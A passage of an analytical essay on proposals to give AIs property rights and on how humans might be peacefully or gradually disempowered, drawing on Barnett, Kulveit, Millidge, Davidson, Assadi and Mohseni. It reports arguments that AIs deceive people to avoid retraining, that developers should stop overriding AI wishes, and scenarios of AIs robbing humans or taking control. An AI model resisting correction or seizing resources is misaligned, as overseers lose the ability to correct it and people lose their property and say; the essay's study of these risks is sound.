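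The essay is also hard to reconcile with Barnett's own proposal. Engineers fix a faulty AI by retraining it, and in 2024 Barnett had argued that AIs deceive people because they fear such changes. He partly answers this in the comments under *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, where he compares later training to raising a child. He says overriding an AI's wishes becomes wrong only once it has developed coherent long-term goals of its own. Developers could then learn from each generation and correct the next, but they could no longer correct the AIs they had already freed, which would be the ones that had money and plans.

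### Losing control peacefully

The January 2025 post makes a moral case that doesn't depend on freedom being good for humans. Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AIs kill or rob humans, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth and influence but keep their lives and property. He compares the peaceful kind to the decline of the landed aristocracy during industrialization, when landowners lost their dominance as a class but many grew richer by investing in the new industries. Barnett would accept a similar outcome for humans.

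Barnett's main moral principle is that what a mind is made of shouldn't decide whether it deserves freedom. He imagines parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them, then brainwash the child when it develops a wish of its own, even one as harmless as collecting paperclips. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks AI developers plan something very similar. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that morality is about satisfying the preferences of any mind able to have them. A commenter, Guillaume Corlouer, objected that an AI might have preferences but no conscious experience, in which case satisfying them might have no value in itself.

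Barnett (2025), in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, argues that protecting AIs from harm isn't enough. A law that gives pigs more room improves their welfare but leaves them under the farmer's complete control. Barnett thinks welfare laws suit animals, which can't sign contracts or argue in court. AIs that can do both would be more like adult humans, who need the freedom to choose their work, earn money and own things. One reader replied that focusing on these freedoms would shift attention from the most vulnerable AIs to the most powerful, and that preventing torture matters more than letting anyone start a business. Barnett answered that an AI that owned its own hardware would be harder to torture.

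Legal freedom may make little difference to an AI trained to please. A commenter on the January post predicted that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal rights, it would sign them all back to its maker, Anthropic, when asked nicely.

Barnett separates the moral question from the question of safety. He grants that someone who expects even slightly misaligned AIs to revolt could consistently insist on controlling them. Such a person might agree that AIs deserve freedom and conclude that nobody should build them, as several of his readers did. Someone who doesn't care about AIs at all might still support property rights for them as a safety measure, to be withdrawn if it failed.

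The distinction matters because Barnett's values affect what he counts as a good result. Kaspar Brandner, another commenter, feared that a fast-growing population of AIs with rights would leave humans with little wealth or power. Barnett replied that population growth usually enriches the people already there, especially those who own capital, and that societies could limit the number of AIs if necessary. In January 2025 Brandner granted that humans might grow richer but thought they could still end up powerless, in "a golden cage we can never escape". He added that AIs might eventually use their political power to abolish the laws protecting humans. Barnett's reply had addressed the worry about poverty much better than the worry about power.

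Barnett accepts that humans could be violently disempowered, but in June 2025 he wrote that for people now alive, the benefits of faster progress outweigh this risk. A person who cares more about later generations, or about humans staying in charge, could agree with all his forecasts and still reject his policy.

### The law in late 2026

No country is known to let an AI own property in its own name. A company that lets a program make its decisions comes close, but the company is the legal owner, and people have to set it up. One of Barnett's readers suggested giving rights to something like a company, with its own charter, history and accounts, rather than to a model alone, and Barnett agreed.

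Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prevent AIs from owning property. Legislatures can repeal such laws, but an AI that knew about them would have good reason to doubt a promise of lasting rights.

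On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. In *Report from the Vatican*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes him as also saying that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people must be ready to reject some of its uses. Barnett, by contrast, had said that the arrival of AIs with long-term plans seemed inevitable.

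The Pope's worry about responsibility has a practical side, because a free AI may be unable to pay for the damage it does. If an AI with savings of $1,000 does $1 million of damage and the law holds only the AI responsible, the victim can recover at most $1,000. A legislature could make the developer pay the rest, but the developer would then want to control what the AI does, and Barnett's proposal works by taking that control away. Compulsory insurance, which Hanson favors, could cover ordinary accidents without returning control to the developer.

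## Critics who expect gradual change and still expect humans to lose

Hanson and Barnett both rely on AI improving gradually, with many organizations sharing the progress. Some critics accept this and still expect humans to lose what they own. Vladimir Slepnev made this argument in a 2018 LessWrong post, *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*. He supposes that no project gets far ahead and that AI peacefully makes the whole world richer. Even then, he argues, keeping biological humans alive would become a worse and worse use of land and energy compared with what AIs could do with the same resources. Slepnev doubts that property rights would hold for long under this pressure.

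Suppose a woman lives on a plot of land that is worth as much to her as to the AIs next door. If its value to the AIs doubles every year and its value to her stays the same, they will value it about 1,000 times as much as she does after ten years, and about a million times as much after twenty.

While the law holds, this makes her rich, because she can sell or rent the plot to the AIs that bid for it. The ratio alone doesn't make theft more tempting. If everything else the AIs own has also doubled in value every year, her plot is worth the same fraction of their wealth as before, and a thief has proportionally more to lose. Her title is in danger mainly if AIs can take her land without endangering their own.

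Hanson expects AIs that robbed humans to end up robbing one another. Slepnev thinks they could avoid this, because they would gain much less from robbing one another. Suppose a human gets 1 from a plot of land that would give an AI 1,000, while a second AI already gets 900 from the plot beside it. Taking the human's plot adds 999. Taking the other AI's plot adds only 100, and the two AIs can get the same 100 without a fight by sharing the better method. A human could not catch up this way. Slepnev expects even uploaded humans to waste resources by AI standards, for instance because they would have too many neurons.

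He points out that farmers took land from nomads by force instead of buying it, and says English landowners also used force to enclose common land. Parliament in fact authorized much of the enclosure through individual acts. If anything, this helps his case, because villagers lost the use of the commons while the landowners' own titles stayed as secure as ever. His argument is weaker if some AIs can't install the latest improvements, or refuse to because the improvements would change their goals. Those AIs would then fear becoming outdated, as Barnett expects.

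### Systems that no longer need people

Slepnev's AIs still have to use force in the end. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control of their civilization without any AI attacking them or even seeking power. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people because people can steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without people.

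Employers need workers, and they sell much of what they make to wage earners. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, so even rulers who care nothing for their subjects have reason to keep them alive and fairly content. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that stopped its followers from working or eating would die out with them. These reasons to serve people disappear once AIs replace them as workers, soldiers, clerks and makers of culture.

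People still have their votes and their money, but as the economy, government and culture each drift away from serving them, the checks on the others weaken. For example, firms might replace most of their staff with AIs because their competitors do. Income tax revenue then falls, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and gives their wishes more weight than those of voters. People would normally protest and elect someone else, but AIs now write most of the news and entertainment, much of it for the same companies, and many people come to see the change as progress. The government does little to slow automation, so more people lose their jobs and have less money to support a newspaper or a party of their own.

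*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar end state. In its account, institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and work around it, until people still have their votes and formal authority but no longer decide anything important.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI revenue to rentier states, which are funded by oil instead of their citizens' work. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where most citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say in government. The oil states suggest that rulers who don't need their people's labor may still provide for them, at least while money is plentiful and rulers and people belong to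 the same nation. The paper recommends taxing AI use soon, before governments lose their reasons to care about their citizens.

### What property law rests on

Tom Davidson, who had co-written the survey of economic research on agents and AI risk, replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He agreed that people would stop earning wages, but expected some of them to keep owning capital and live well off it.

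Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied in the comments that property rights seem very stable to people in Britain or the United States, but exist only because a state enforces them. The same is true of any tax on AIs that pays people an income, so more would depend on the state than before. Davidson asked why, since all property already depends on the state completely. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that someone who loses her savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems a good answer, and it also applies to Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees.

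Kulveit returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly everything people can.) Most economic models, he writes, assume that property is secure. In practice, someone has to be strong enough to protect it, able to see what is going on, and willing to enforce it neutrally. If a forecast rests on ten assumptions that could each overturn it, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6 percent of the time. An economist who works on advanced AI largely agreed in the comments, and said that journals prefer small changes to familiar models. The criticism fits formal models like Hanson's from 1998 better than it fits Hanson's essays, which give reasons why AIs would enforce property.

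Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks economic reasoning also tends to leave out threats and commitments. Economists usually ask what is worth doing next, given how things stand. By that standard, a court shouldn't spend $10,000 to punish a man who stole $100. Courts do it anyway, and if they didn't, thieves would take anything worth less than the cost of a trial. Ngo regards this willingness to punish at a loss as the foundation of property rights. He also cites Britain's defense of the Falkland Islands, which a cost-benefit analysis couldn't justify but which discourages other attacks.

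One reader objected that economists can explain such commitments with repeated games, the method Salib and Goldstein use. That is fair, but someone still has to keep the commitment. If AIs run the courts, they will spend $10,000 to punish the theft of $100 from a human only if they benefit from a reputation for punishing every theft, or if engineers have managed to make them care about the law.

Humans might also lose their property legally. J Bostock suggested on LessWrong that AIs might vote for ruinous taxes on land and matter. Suppose a plot is worth 1,000 and brings its owner 100 a year, and the AIs pass an annual tax of 2 percent of land value. She owes 20 in the first year. If the plot's value doubles every year while her income from it stays at 100, she owes 160 in the fourth year and has to sell. She gets a high price, but the same tax applies wherever she moves. AIs that use their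 land intensively can pay easily, so they have little reason to fear the tax. Another LessWrong user answered that others could later use the same tactic against the AIs, that strong property rights suit everyone when nobody knows who will be powerful next, and that humans even tolerate groups like the Amish. Bostock asked how uncertain and how dependent on trade the AIs would have to be for this to protect humans, but got no figures. Denying AIs the vote would help, and Salib and Goldstein don't think AIs need it. But legislators who rely on AIs to draft and explain their bills might pass the same tax anyway.

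### Do idle owners keep their share?

Davidson argued that if AIs can't own anything, all income from capital goes to human owners, however little work they do. If AIs do earn wages, these may stay near running costs, as Hanson also expects, so AIs would save little, and governments could tax their income at more than 50 percent. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that by the same reasoning no company could ever grow, and that some AIs would earn more than they cost to run, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that wages wouldn't exactly equal running costs, but expected them to come close.

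The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) that owners lose ground even in a peaceful economy. Index funds hold today's large companies, but most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, many of which start small and need little outside money. Owners also can't charge the full value of what they supply. For example, a landowner whose field earns 100 as a farm may gladly rent it to a factory for 150. If the factory makes 1,000 there, its founder keeps 850 and can buy land of his own. Shareholders also have little control over managers even now, when those managers are human and work at human speed.

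Small losses add up. If humans lose 1 percent of what they own to AIs in every round of investment, they have 37 percent left after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of the value of new growth. If their share of wealth halved each round, they would own less than 0.1 percent after ten rounds.

AIs can only build up this capital if the law allows them to own things or doesn't prevent it. Otherwise the gains go to people, such as the founders of AI companies. The property rights proposed by Salib and Goldstein, and by Barnett, might therefore make an attack less likely but also make humans' share of wealth fall faster.

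A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that loyal AIs would prevent the decline. By analogy, if aristocrats had owned, say, 60 percent of the capital, and 60 percent of industrialists and workers had been devoted entirely to enriching them, the aristocrats would have kept their share through industrialization. This seems right, but it makes human property depend on alignment, as Alexander's reply to Lermen does.

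Like Barnett, Millidge compares humans with the landed aristocracy, which had become minor or irrelevant within 100 to 200 years of the start of industrialization. His readers disagreed about how badly the nobles did. One said their heirs are still very rich on average. Another answered that this overlooks the families that fell, such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A third quoted an estimate of 3 to 4 million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, about 2 percent of the population, and doubted that close to that share lives on land rents today. Many idle owners have kept their property for centuries, especially in Britain. Elsewhere, many lost theirs to revolution and conquest, and these cases are poor evidence for either a peaceful decline or the safety of property.

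Kulveit prefers the example of kings. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and its history goes back to medieval customs collectors, but the king no longer has much say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose power gradually. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. He thought a closer parallel would be AIs violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering. He is probably right that people with formal power seldom give it up without a fight. Still, today's royal family is rich, safe and nearly powerless, which is roughly what Hanson hopes for humanity.

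### Advisers for everyone

People who can't understand an AI economy could hire AI advisers that can. Davidson relies heavily on this argument. He doubts that the few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies would lose control by accident if honest, superhuman advisers were warning them about it. He expects power to become extremely concentrated among such people, and thinks this is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power after engineers have solved alignment. That outcome would refute the claim that humans as a group must lose, but most people would still lose power. In 2025, as one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even if they had good advice.

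In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit (2025) imagines that everyone has a personally loyal AI. Companies and governments would have them too, and could afford better ones. Companies now depend on human thinking, so someone who sues one may face better lawyers than her own, but they are still human. In Kulveit's example, her cheap model would instead face the most powerful one on the market, running at full cost. A company's AIs could also share information and work toward one goal, while a million citizens' AIs would each serve a different person. Kulveit thinks such representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state that works to keep its citizens powerful. A reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally capable representative and let them all debate in a giant parliament, but he admitted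 that this would work only if the government also banned stronger private AIs.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit considers researchers who expect future aligned AIs to solve the problem. He asks how people would have obtained a superhuman AI aligned to them, given who is building such systems and why.

Advisers can also change the people they advise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe into a mathematical model. The AI in the model can only answer questions, and it has a goal other than its user's control over her life. Its advice affects how much she will rely on it later. The model makes it possible to prove or disprove, under stated assumptions, that limiting an AI to advice keeps people in charge.

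*Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes an experiment on what AI training rewards. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that might lead an AI to take over a user's judgment, for example by settling a question about her values for her. They drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used preference models, which predict what people will like, to pick the best. At least one of these models sometimes picked an answer that took over the user's judgment when better alternatives were available. The researchers suggest that people may also favor such answers in the short term. The prompts weren't typical, so the experiment can't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. But it gives some reason to doubt that the market will supply the advisers Davidson has in mind.

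Davidson made a similar argument against his own view. In his version, companies sell AIs that flatter their users, and people adopt ideologies that excuse handing over control. Anyone who wants to compete must use AIs that spend more than 99 percent of what they produce on their own aims. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought people might give up control even with honest advice. Someone might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterward, and others would have to accept similar deals to keep up.

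### A small share and the chance to resist

Like Hanson and Barnett, Millidge thinks humans might live in great abundance even while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. He thinks their long-run survival depends on how hard AIs compete and whether AIs want the same resources as humans. Davidson expects that keeping everyone now alive would be very cheap, even if each person could have up to eight children at first.

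One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that a state or a few very rich owners could easily pay for this, but doubted they would want to. They might prefer to spend the money on a simulation of humanity's greatest moments, or on AIs that imitate the best of us. A generous welfare system could also attract fraud. If every human received an income, someone might produce huge numbers of frozen embryos, legally attach an AI mind to each, and claim the payments. The law would need a definition of a human that AIs couldn't exploit, and people would have to be able to keep it in force.

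Davidson also hopes that people will notice a gradual problem and respond. The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a related criticism of the 2025 paper in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed how others used it. He expects major conflict, perhaps set off by the mere prospect of very powerful AI, and thinks it could slow, divert or reverse the trend. This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but conflict could also speed up the decline if governments that feared their rivals handed more decisions to AIs.

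*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humans losing both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on AIs doesn't meet this definition by itself, because people may still be able to replace what they depend on, as a patient can find another surgeon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely accepts the 2025 paper, wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good proposal for avoiding the outcome.

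In the past, people without much property gained influence partly by refusing to work, pay taxes or fight. A general strike would still be a serious threat if AIs did a tenth of all work, but it would have little effect if they did 99 percent. Davidson's plan to respond once the problem becomes clear therefore works best if that happens early, while governments and companies still need people.

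## Assadi's case for property rights when human labor has no value

Guive Assadi expects human work to become worthless, but he thinks people could still keep what they own. Many critics who expect gradual change think people will lose their property once nobody needs their work. In *The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026, Assadi supposes that humans live entirely on income from their property. He argues that AIs would leave them alone because any AI that helped to rob them would have to fear for its own property. His argument doesn't depend on AIs liking humans or on their buying anything from humans, though Salib and Goldstein's does depend on such trade.

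Assadi's employer, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI laboratories, so it profits when AI development speeds up. His proposal could still cost the industry a lot of money, because AIs would be free to refuse work.

### Property as a focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. The booth's only special advantage is that each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

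Philosophers have explained property as a convention since David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *A Positive Account of Rights* (Cato Unbound, 2010), David Friedman described civil order as a set of imaginary lines around what each person feels entitled to and will defend even at great loss. He argued that police can't fully explain this order, because something must also make the police do their job.

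Assadi applies this to AIs. If some of them seize human property, they cross a line that everyone had relied on, and each AI has to guess where the new line is. AIs that fear they may be robbed next will work and invest less, which leaves less to buy. This can hurt even an AI that is too strong to rob. Suppose seizing human property raises its income from 100 to 102. If fear then cuts the economy's output by 3 percent, and the AI's income falls in proportion, it ends up with about 99.

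Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution and easily win a war, and each of their residents would gain roughly $3,000. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterward. As evidence of the damage such seizures do, he cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing factories and crops between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

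Russia's civil war accounts for some of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also robbed the people who grew the food, whereas the humans in Assadi's scenario produce nothing. A closer comparison is Japan's land reform after the Second World War. The government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and the economy grew rapidly for decades. The landlords kept their other property, so this wasn't total expropriation, but it shows that a state can take a great deal from rentiers without frightening everyone else.

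Assadi thinks property became important when large societies needed it to coordinate, not because humans have an instinct to respect it that AIs would lack. He points out that in many earlier hunter-gatherer groups, a skilled hunter who refused to share his meat risked ridicule, exile and even murder. This partly answers Byrnes, who doubted that AIs would respect rules without the human drive to fit in. However, the hunter-gatherers also show that a group can adopt compulsory sharing and keep it for a very long time.

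### Three arrangements that leave humans out

Assadi considers three other focal points that AIs could settle on. One is that a single superintelligence owns everything. He accepts that property law wouldn't restrain such an AI, but thinks a takeoff fast enough to produce one is unlikely (perhaps 5 to 10 percent).

He expects a slower change because AIs have an uneven mix of abilities. The AIs of 2025 could solve very hard mathematics problems but often couldn't book a flight, which a person with the same mathematical ability can nearly always do. Such gaps give AIs and humans reasons to work together for years, while AIs build up savings and contracts under human law. This example is aging quickly, but the argument still works if other gaps last long enough for AIs to come to rely on the shared system.

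Another possibility is that only AIs with superhuman powers of coordination have rights. If these AIs could act as one, they would hardly need property among themselves. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a bargain, because each may have to hide how strong it is and may be unable to bind its future self. Showing each other their code wouldn't solve this, because a neural network is hard to interpret even for the AI that runs on it. AIs could jointly design a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements, but one of them might secretly give it a back door, and the less sophisticated ones might be unable to check for one.

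Assadi grants that AIs will probably coordinate better than humans, but he doubts that this alone would lead to robbery. His example is Amazon, which organizes hundreds of thousands of workers with systems that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, yet doesn't take his stock. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a government that is stronger than either of them and run by people much like the seller. In an economy where AIs also run the courts and the police, the seller would lose his main protection.

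The third arrangement gives property rights to AIs only because they are AIs. Lermen expects something like this in *On Owning Galaxies*. Assadi answers that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that any conflict might just as easily be between groups that each include humans and AIs. He adds that denying AIs rights would give all of them a common grievance against humans. After the slave revolt in Haiti, for example, the new ruler ordered the killing of all the French who remained.

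This reply seems weaker than the other two. A focal point has to be easy to notice, and few distinctions are easier to notice than the one between humans and AIs. Some American states already draw it by denying AIs legal personhood. Giving AIs rights would blur the distinction, as Assadi says, but it would become clear again once humans were the only owners who had never done useful work.

### What happened to conquered peoples

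Those who doubt that human property is safe often cite peoples who lost theirs to better-armed invaders. Assadi told AXRP that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India.

He thinks the United States hurt itself when it broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land, because other tribes then had good reason not to trust its offers, which made later wars harder. The case is still awkward for him. The Cherokees had adopted American farming and a similar system of government, but joining the stronger side's institutions didn't save them. And although the Americans faced harder wars after breaking their word, their own property law didn't collapse.

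Tasmania is the clearest case of total expropriation that Assadi knows of. Settlers killed most of the islanders in a brief war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. The islanders had been isolated for about 12,000 years, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. He concludes that AIs are most dangerous if a powerful, separate AI society meets humans suddenly, and much less dangerous if many kinds of AI join human organizations gradually.

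### How wages might improve alignment

Assadi also argues that property rights would push companies to build safer AIs. If an AI could keep its wages, the company that trained it might never recover the cost. Companies would therefore build only AIs they expected to repay them willingly, and would have to learn how to make AIs want to do so. Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, whereas Assadi expects property rights to improve those goals.

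In a February 2026 interview for AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Assadi why the danger of a revolt wouldn't give companies an even stronger reason to be careful. Assadi replied that a company bears only part of that danger. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislators debated whether to abolish slavery. Someone compared slavery to tiger farming, which may profit the farmer but endangers the neighbors.

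For example, suppose $10 million of extra training would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, but the company would suffer only $5 million of that damage. The company would then lose money on the training. Now suppose the AI can keep its wages and will earn $200 million, and the same training raises the share of its wages that it gives the company from 60 to 70 percent. The company gains $20 million, so the training is worth paying for.

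But the wages reward only one kind of good behavior. A company would profit equally from an AI that cared only about its maker and from one that paid faithfully for years because it was waiting for a chance to seize more.

Filan thought property rights would be unnecessary, because a company that could make an AI hand over its wages could presumably make it do anything else the company wanted. Assadi agreed that the rights would have little point if companies were sure to keep this control forever. He expects the first AIs to be fairly easy to align, but doesn't think this is guaranteed. If alignment proves hard, companies won't want to build AIs that keep all the money, so the rights will in effect pause development only when a pause is needed. Even if the first AIs are loyal, the goals of later generations may drift as people change and copy them, and humans would then need property law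 for protection. As a compromise, he suggested that companies could own a share of each AI's income.

Assadi's two arguments are harder to reconcile than he suggests. An AI that gives away all its wages has no savings, so if its goals change, it has no property to lose by joining a revolt. To have something to lose, AIs would have to start saving before their loyalty faded, so companies would have to accept less than they could get.

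### Could AIs rob only the useless?

Filan's main objection was that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. That would include humans but no working AI, so a working AI would seem to have no reason to worry about losing its own.

Assadi replied that the AIs that are useful today will eventually become useless too. He imagined weak A AIs, better B AIs and excellent C AIs. At some point nobody will need the A AIs' labor, but they will still have the savings from their working years. They will then be in the same position as humans, so he argued that a rule letting others rob those who no longer work is bad for anyone who expects to stop working.

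Assadi asked why, if engineers could keep old AIs from becoming obsolete by upgrading them, they couldn't upgrade humans too. Filan answered that people can design AIs to be easy to modify, but human brains didn't evolve to be. That seems right, and an AI that could count on upgrades would have much less reason to protect idle owners. Assadi also suggested that AIs might become obsolete even after technical progress ended, because tastes change. For example, the AIs best at making one fashionable bracelet may be useless when children want another.

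AIs might also find that basing property rights on how property was acquired suits them better than basing them on the owner's usefulness. They could agree to protect what owners have earned by working and seize what they have inherited. A retired AI would keep its savings, but nearly all humans born after the last human jobs disappeared would lose everything. Many governments already tax inheritances, so the idea isn't far-fetched. AIs that wanted to leave money to their successors might object, though nobody knows whether AIs will want that.

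### The strongest AIs

Filan then supposed that some AIs are the best possible and will never become obsolete, so they don't have to fear being robbed after humans are. In his example, they do 60 percent of all work, weaker AIs do 40 percent, and humans do none. Assadi answered that the strongest AIs would still depend on the weaker ones, who might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed.

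Here too, humans would be safer with a small share of the economy than with a large one. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, and the strong AIs pay 40 of it to the weaker ones. If the weaker AIs demand 10 percent more after the strong AIs rob humans, the strong AIs lose 4 a year. They lose overall if the property they took brings in 3 a year, and gain if it brings in 10.

But the strong AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Filan pointed out that human conquerors can't do this. If the other US states conquered Alaska, they couldn't fill it with copies of their best workers. Assadi said that weaker AIs that expected an attack could destroy the data center they ran on and leave nothing to steal, because computers are easier to destroy than land. Filan thought that owners would protect computers better as they became more valuable, and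 both men considered the question open. Assadi added that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive work, so strong AIs that destroyed them would have to build more.

These replies may explain why weaker AIs would survive, but they give less reason to expect that humans would be protected. An AI that can protect itself by threatening to destroy its computer relies less on property law, so it has less reason to care whether the law protects humans. And if small models are always useful, strong AIs have a reason to keep them running but not to let them keep their savings.

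A formal model leads to a similar worry. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them. Humans can stay as well off as they were before AI only if

γ > *x*

Here γ is the fraction of its possible output that the AI would lose in a conflict, and *x* is the fraction of all resources that humans need. If humans need 2 percent of resources, the AI must stand to lose more than 2 percent of its output in a conflict. Mohseni assumes that γ will shrink as AI becomes more productive, because the damage humans can do won't grow as fast.

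Assadi's argument could avoid this problem. If robbing humans makes AIs stop trusting each other, the damage grows along with the AI economy, and γ need not shrink. However, the model treats AI as a single party, which can't lose trust in itself, so it doesn't test Assadi's argument, which depends on AIs remaining divided. Mohseni also points out that a law that outlasts human power needs an enforcer. If that enforcer is an AI, its goals matter a great deal. Assadi could reply that the enforcer owns property too, but this reply works only if the enforcer also believes it could be robbed next.

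### Why people still kill pigs

Filan doubted that conflicts between human groups were the right comparison, because AIs might surpass humans as much as humans surpass animals. Assadi replied, as Grace had, that people can't explain an offer to an animal. Filan said that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people kill pigs anyway.

Assadi answered that animals kill one another and sometimes kill people, so humans and animals have never shared a rule against killing. Filan noticed that this changed the argument. AIs were supposed to spare humans, however humans behaved, because stronger AIs might later treat those AIs the same way. By that reasoning, people should spare pigs for fear of how AIs will treat people.

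Assadi said that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. He added that he might go back to being a vegetarian. Filan's impression was that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. This is modest evidence against Assadi, because these people have thought about stronger successors more than almost anyone and most of them still eat meat. They may doubt that AIs will care what they ate, but an AI could equally doubt that its successors will care how it treated humans.

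The comparison has limits, since people want pigs in particular, while human bodies contain only a tiny part of the matter an AI could use. AIs would gain much more from taking humans' land and energy. Assadi also said he would be much less hopeful if humans were attacking AIs, because the AIs would then have a reason to kill humans that didn't threaten peaceful owners.

### Better ways to coordinate

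Language and trade let humans cooperate in ways that other animals can't. Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if no further advance of this kind were possible. For example, AIs might be able to accurately simulate a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether it would ever cheat.

Assadi agreed that this could happen and gave several reasons why it might not endanger humans. The leap may never come. Even if it does, large differences in sophistication haven't led to robbery among people who started out under the same law. AIs that couldn't make the leap would fear being next, and humans might upgrade themselves to take part. A simulation of a human brain might cost much more to run than an AI, but he saw this as a reason not to hire humans rather than a reason to rob them.

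Assadi's argument, though, relies on AIs being unsure what other AIs will do after humans are robbed. If AIs could simulate one another accurately, a group of them could check beforehand that robbing humans wouldn't lead them to rob each other. Accurate simulations would weaken his case even if humans could run them too.

### Losing only part of what humans own

Humans could also lose a great deal without losing everything. Thomas Jefferson wanted to get American Indian tribes to take up modern farming, which needs much less land than hunting, and then press them into selling the rest of their land. Assadi guessed that they might have kept about a tenth of it. He told AXRP that this plan was economically rational, though he didn't claim it was just. By his account, then, a stronger group can profit from taking most of what a weaker group has.

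Filan asked whether humans might fight a war and lose 10 percent of their property. Seven such wars would leave them with less than half of it. Assadi thinks such a war is much more likely if humans deny AIs property. He expects AIs to own most things eventually whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest it. *Dos Capital* treats the same prediction as a reason to doubt that humans would stay in control. Assadi concludes from it that AIs with rights can get rich without fighting. He still expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

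Filan also worried that once one AI had tried to seize human property, the others would have less reason to hold back. Even if each AI had only a 0.5 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one of 200 would try is about 63 percent, assuming they act independently. Assadi thought AIs might police one another, just as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land. Filan replied that it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson, the president who took the land.

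Mohseni models when policing is enough to stop theft, assuming that AIs that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose law-abiding AIs leave humans 2 percent of resources, while thieves leave them nothing. Thieves spread if penalties take less than 2 percent of their resources on average. If the police catch half of them and confiscate 10 percent of what they have, the average loss is 5 percent, and thieves die out. But if the police are AIs from the same population, enforcement weakens as more of them become thieves. With these numbers, thieves take over once they make up more than 60 percent of all AIs. If the average loss starts at only 2.5 percent, they take over once they make up just over 20 percent.

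Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at very roughly 5 to 10 percent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, suddenly outgrows the rest of the economy. Property rights can't prevent this, so he suggested separate measures, such as punitive damages for companies that nearly cause it.

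His argument needs the following assumptions:

- No single AI or united group of AIs becomes able to do without everyone else.
- AIs join the human property system while they still need it, and have savings of their own before their goals drift.
- AIs differ in ability, and most expect to become obsolete or depend on others who do.
- AIs care about what they will own in the future and want things that money can buy.
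- AIs can't agree on a reliable rule that excludes humans and protects themselves.
- AIs don't hate humans, and humans don't give them a reason to by attacking them.

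## Where the two camps still disagree

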